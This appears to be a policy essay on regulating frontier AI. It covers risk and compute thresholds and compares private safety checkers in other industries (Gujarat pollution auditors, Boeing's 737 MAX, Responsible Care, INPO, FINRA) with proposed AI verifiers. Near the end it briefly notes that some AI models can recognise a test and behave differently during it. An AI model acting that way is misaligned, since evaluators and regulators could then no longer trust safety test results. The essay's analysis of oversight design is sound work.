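The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't leave value judgements entirely to others, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An evaluator who reports that a model is safe after failing ten times to get it to help design a weapon has judged that ten attempts are enough. Setting a compute threshold requires the same kind of judgement, even if the threshold is used only as a filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* observes that a threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily. Choosing 10²⁵ operations over 10²⁶ therefore involves deciding whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden the developers of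 a safe one.

Rudner's point makes the division less clear. It gives experts a reason to say openly which mistakes they tried hardest to avoid, so that a legislature can choose differently, but it doesn't give them a right to decide for everyone. On Raz's view, researchers have a stronger claim to tell a regulator how to count FLOP than where to set the threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A risk threshold is the probability of a given harm above which the risk is unacceptable. A capability threshold is an ability that would bring a model to that level of risk, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which models are examined for that ability. A legislature could, for example, decide that no model may add more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Researchers would then work out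 which abilities would create that chance and how large a training run has to be before those abilities become likely. As algorithms improved, researchers could lower the compute threshold without anyone having to reconsider the acceptable risk.

Nobody can yet estimate those probabilities well enough to apply such a limit with confidence, which may be why neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains one. Both laws set compute thresholds but leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the developers' own safety plans.

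## How private safety regulators have performed in other industries

When a law lets a developer decide in its own safety plan how much risk is acceptable, the public depends on whoever checks the plan. Other industries have relied on private checkers for decades, and some checkers have done far better than others. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. Elsewhere, companies and governments chose their own arrangements, so it is harder to tell how much difference private regulation made.

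### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays the auditor. An auditor could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

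Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. They left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
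- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they too reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

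Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and nearly all of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, so their owners had little to fear from an honest report.

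Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The pool held money raised for the study, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into such a pool themselves. The trial therefore didn't test whether companies would try to influence a pool they paid for.

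### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long let private engineers do much of the checking required to certify a new aircraft. At Boeing, these engineers were employees whom the company selected and paid. The FAA supervised them and could keep any task for itself, but it kept fewer as work on the 737 MAX went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had handed Boeing 28 of 87 certification plans early in the process and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

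The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA certification engineers later told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

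In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes.

Boeing's case shows that a public regulator's power to overrule a private checker isn't enough by itself. The FAA could have taken back any task it had delegated to Boeing. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

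The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are better evidence against letting a company choose and employ its own examiners than against delegation in general. They involved only one aircraft programme, and American air travel had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated certification work. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and prohibited their managers from interfering with it.

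### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no targets for pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much.

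Each company also assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but a decade later it had expelled none.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the releases by toxicity, and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They found no evidence that the programme had improved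 members' performance, and were cautious about saying that it had made it worse.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the same period. The comparison with non-members makes it hard to credit the programme for this, though a comparison of members alone before and after 1989 might easily have suggested that the programme worked.

Companies choose whether to join the programme, which can distort comparisons between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

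Their results for accidents were much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The programme plausibly worked better for accidents than for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

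The programme's defenders said it had improved since the years King and Lenox studied. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted one who pointed to a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 the programme introduced a broader requirement for outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that this requirement had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an outside certificate makes a plant safer. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the inspected company hired its own auditor.

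The programme may have been more successful at protecting chemical companies from one another's bad publicity. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This protection helped the companies, but it may have weakened their reason to police each other. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how each company is tempted to let the others do the work, because the whole industry often shares the harm when self-regulation fails.

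### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong common interest in doing so because a second meltdown might have led the government to close every reactor in the country.

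INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant and tells the utility's chief executive what needs fixing. It has also shared grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has had to face peers who knew its grades.

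A bad grade can also cost a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law gives utilities another reason to care about safety at each other's plants. If the victims' compensation after an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

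INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needs this support. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's directors a scathing account of its management, and the utility's two top executives soon left.

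American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and only about one a year by the mid-1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules over the same years, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running, so both could also have contributed to the improvement.

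INPO hasn't caught every safety problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time.

INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC withhold its copies from a citizens' group. Secrecy probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes, but people living near a plant can't find out its grade. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard this counts against INPO, although the NRC publishes its own inspection reports.

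### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, oversees roughly 3,000 firms. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public has to join.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invites public comment before deciding whether to approve a change to FINRA's rules. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

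In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If the firm had already closed by then, an appeal would have been of little use to it.

FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and it publishes their disciplinary records. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore gives customers useful information about bad advisers, but it doesn't keep many of them out of the industry.

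It is hard to say whether the SEC would do better alone, because no similar group of brokers is regulated only by a public body. Bernard Madoff's fraud suggests that it might not. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage for years without exposing him, though he ran the fraud through an investment business largely outside their authority. The SEC had authority over that business and received repeated warnings, but it missed the fraud too. FINRA has less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, who defrauded investors of about $7 billion. Its own review found that several people had warned it about him years before the fraud collapsed.

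### What went with better results

| Case | Who pays the checkers | Who chooses them | Consequences of a bad result | Can a public body overrule them? | Does one failure hurt the others? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Closure or fines, mostly for extreme pollution | Yes | Hardly | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new rules | A central pool | Researchers, at random | As under the old rules | Yes | Hardly | False readings down 80%; less pollution |
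| Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA supervision | The FAA can refuse approval | Yes, but it saw too little | Somewhat | Two crashes |
| Responsible Care, early years | Each member | Members assessed themselves | Expulsion, which nobody suffered | No | Yes, through reputation | Pollution no better; perhaps fewer accidents |
| INPO | All members | INPO | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | The NRC can close a plant | Yes, severely | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
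| FINRA | All members | FINRA | Fines and bans | Yes, on rules and penalties | Somewhat | Mixed |

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is funded by its members' dues and seems to have worked well, so industry funding doesn't always compromise inspections. But a utility that dislikes its INPO grade can't switch to a more lenient inspector, whereas a factory owner in Gujarat could. Whether the inspected company can replace its inspector probably matters most. This is worrying for the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer would choose among licensed verifiers.

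Sanctions also seem to matter, provided someone uses them. Responsible Care's rules allowed expulsion and Gujarat could revoke an auditor's licence, but neither threat was enough to produce honest or effective self-regulation. INPO's members, by contrast, faced higher insurance premiums and a regulator that had shown it would close a plant.

A public body with the power to overrule helps only if it knows what is going on. The FAA had more legal power over Boeing than the NRC needed at Peach Bottom, but some FAA engineers didn't know what the software could do. The NRC had its own inspectors at nuclear plants. In Gujarat, the regulator had always had the power to close factories, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution when it began receiving honest readings.

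When one company's failures damage a whole industry, its members may try to improve or merely to look better. A publicity campaign couldn't protect nuclear utilities from another meltdown, but chemical companies could hope to repair their reputation without cutting pollution. King and Lenox suspect this is one reason the chemical industry's programme did so little.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. INPO might have succeeded more because of the nature of nuclear power than because of anything in the table. Only the Gujarat trial isolates the effect of changing the rules, and even that trial changed several rules at once.

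King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". These could be public regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and nonprofits that publicise a company's performance. METR and similar groups could publicise AI developers' performance without any power to make rules, if the developers gave them enough access.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) supports private standards for AI but concedes that they aren't binding and that industry may capture them. It argues that critics should compare private standards with actual government regulation instead of an ideal version of it. The 737 MAX and Madoff cases support this argument, since public regulators failed in both. But members of Responsible Care, a private standard for chemical companies, could largely ignore it, and their record on pollution is poor even compared with that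 of companies that never joined.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks like the most encouraging precedent for an American AI standards body, because nuclear power and frontier AI both involve a small number of companies with a technology that frightens the public. But when INPO was founded, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed and could close a reactor. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such regulator behind it, so a developer could ignore its inspectors and go on training. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a regulator with that kind of power behind them.

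AI developers also compete more fiercely than American utilities did in 1979, when most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the government controlled. A utility would not have lost customers by showing a neighbouring utility how to run its control room. An AI developer that explains its safeguards to a rival may reveal how its model works.

AI developers don't have to compensate the victims of each other's disasters. A law modelled on nuclear insurance could make them. If five developers each had to pay up to $2 billion towards a catastrophe that any of them caused, all five would have reason to want strict inspections. They would also have reason to keep newcomers out, so a public body would have to decide who could join.

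The most serious difference is in measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe ten days later and check whether the auditor had told the truth. Two teams can also run the same test on an AI model, but agreement shows only that the test is repeatable. Both teams may still be wrong about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

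For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their example. They concluded that established international standards bodies should handle well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to faster-moving partners. Researchers have studied unfair algorithms for decades and still disagree about what counts as fair. Catastrophic risk is a newer subject with far fewer incidents to learn from, so a private regulator would probably find it even harder to standardise.

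Some of a verifier's work is easier to check, such as confirming whether a developer ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time. For this work, legislators could follow Gujarat's example by having an independent team repeat a random fifth of each verifier's checks and by paying verifiers more for accuracy.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year of their study. If only four organisations were qualified to assess frontier models, a developer would be assigned the same one again a quarter of the time. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Frontier AI is surely one of these, but a verifier that spends several years with one developer may grow too close to it.

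Outsiders might struggle to prove that a private AI regulator was failing. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and no comparable public record exists for AI developers.
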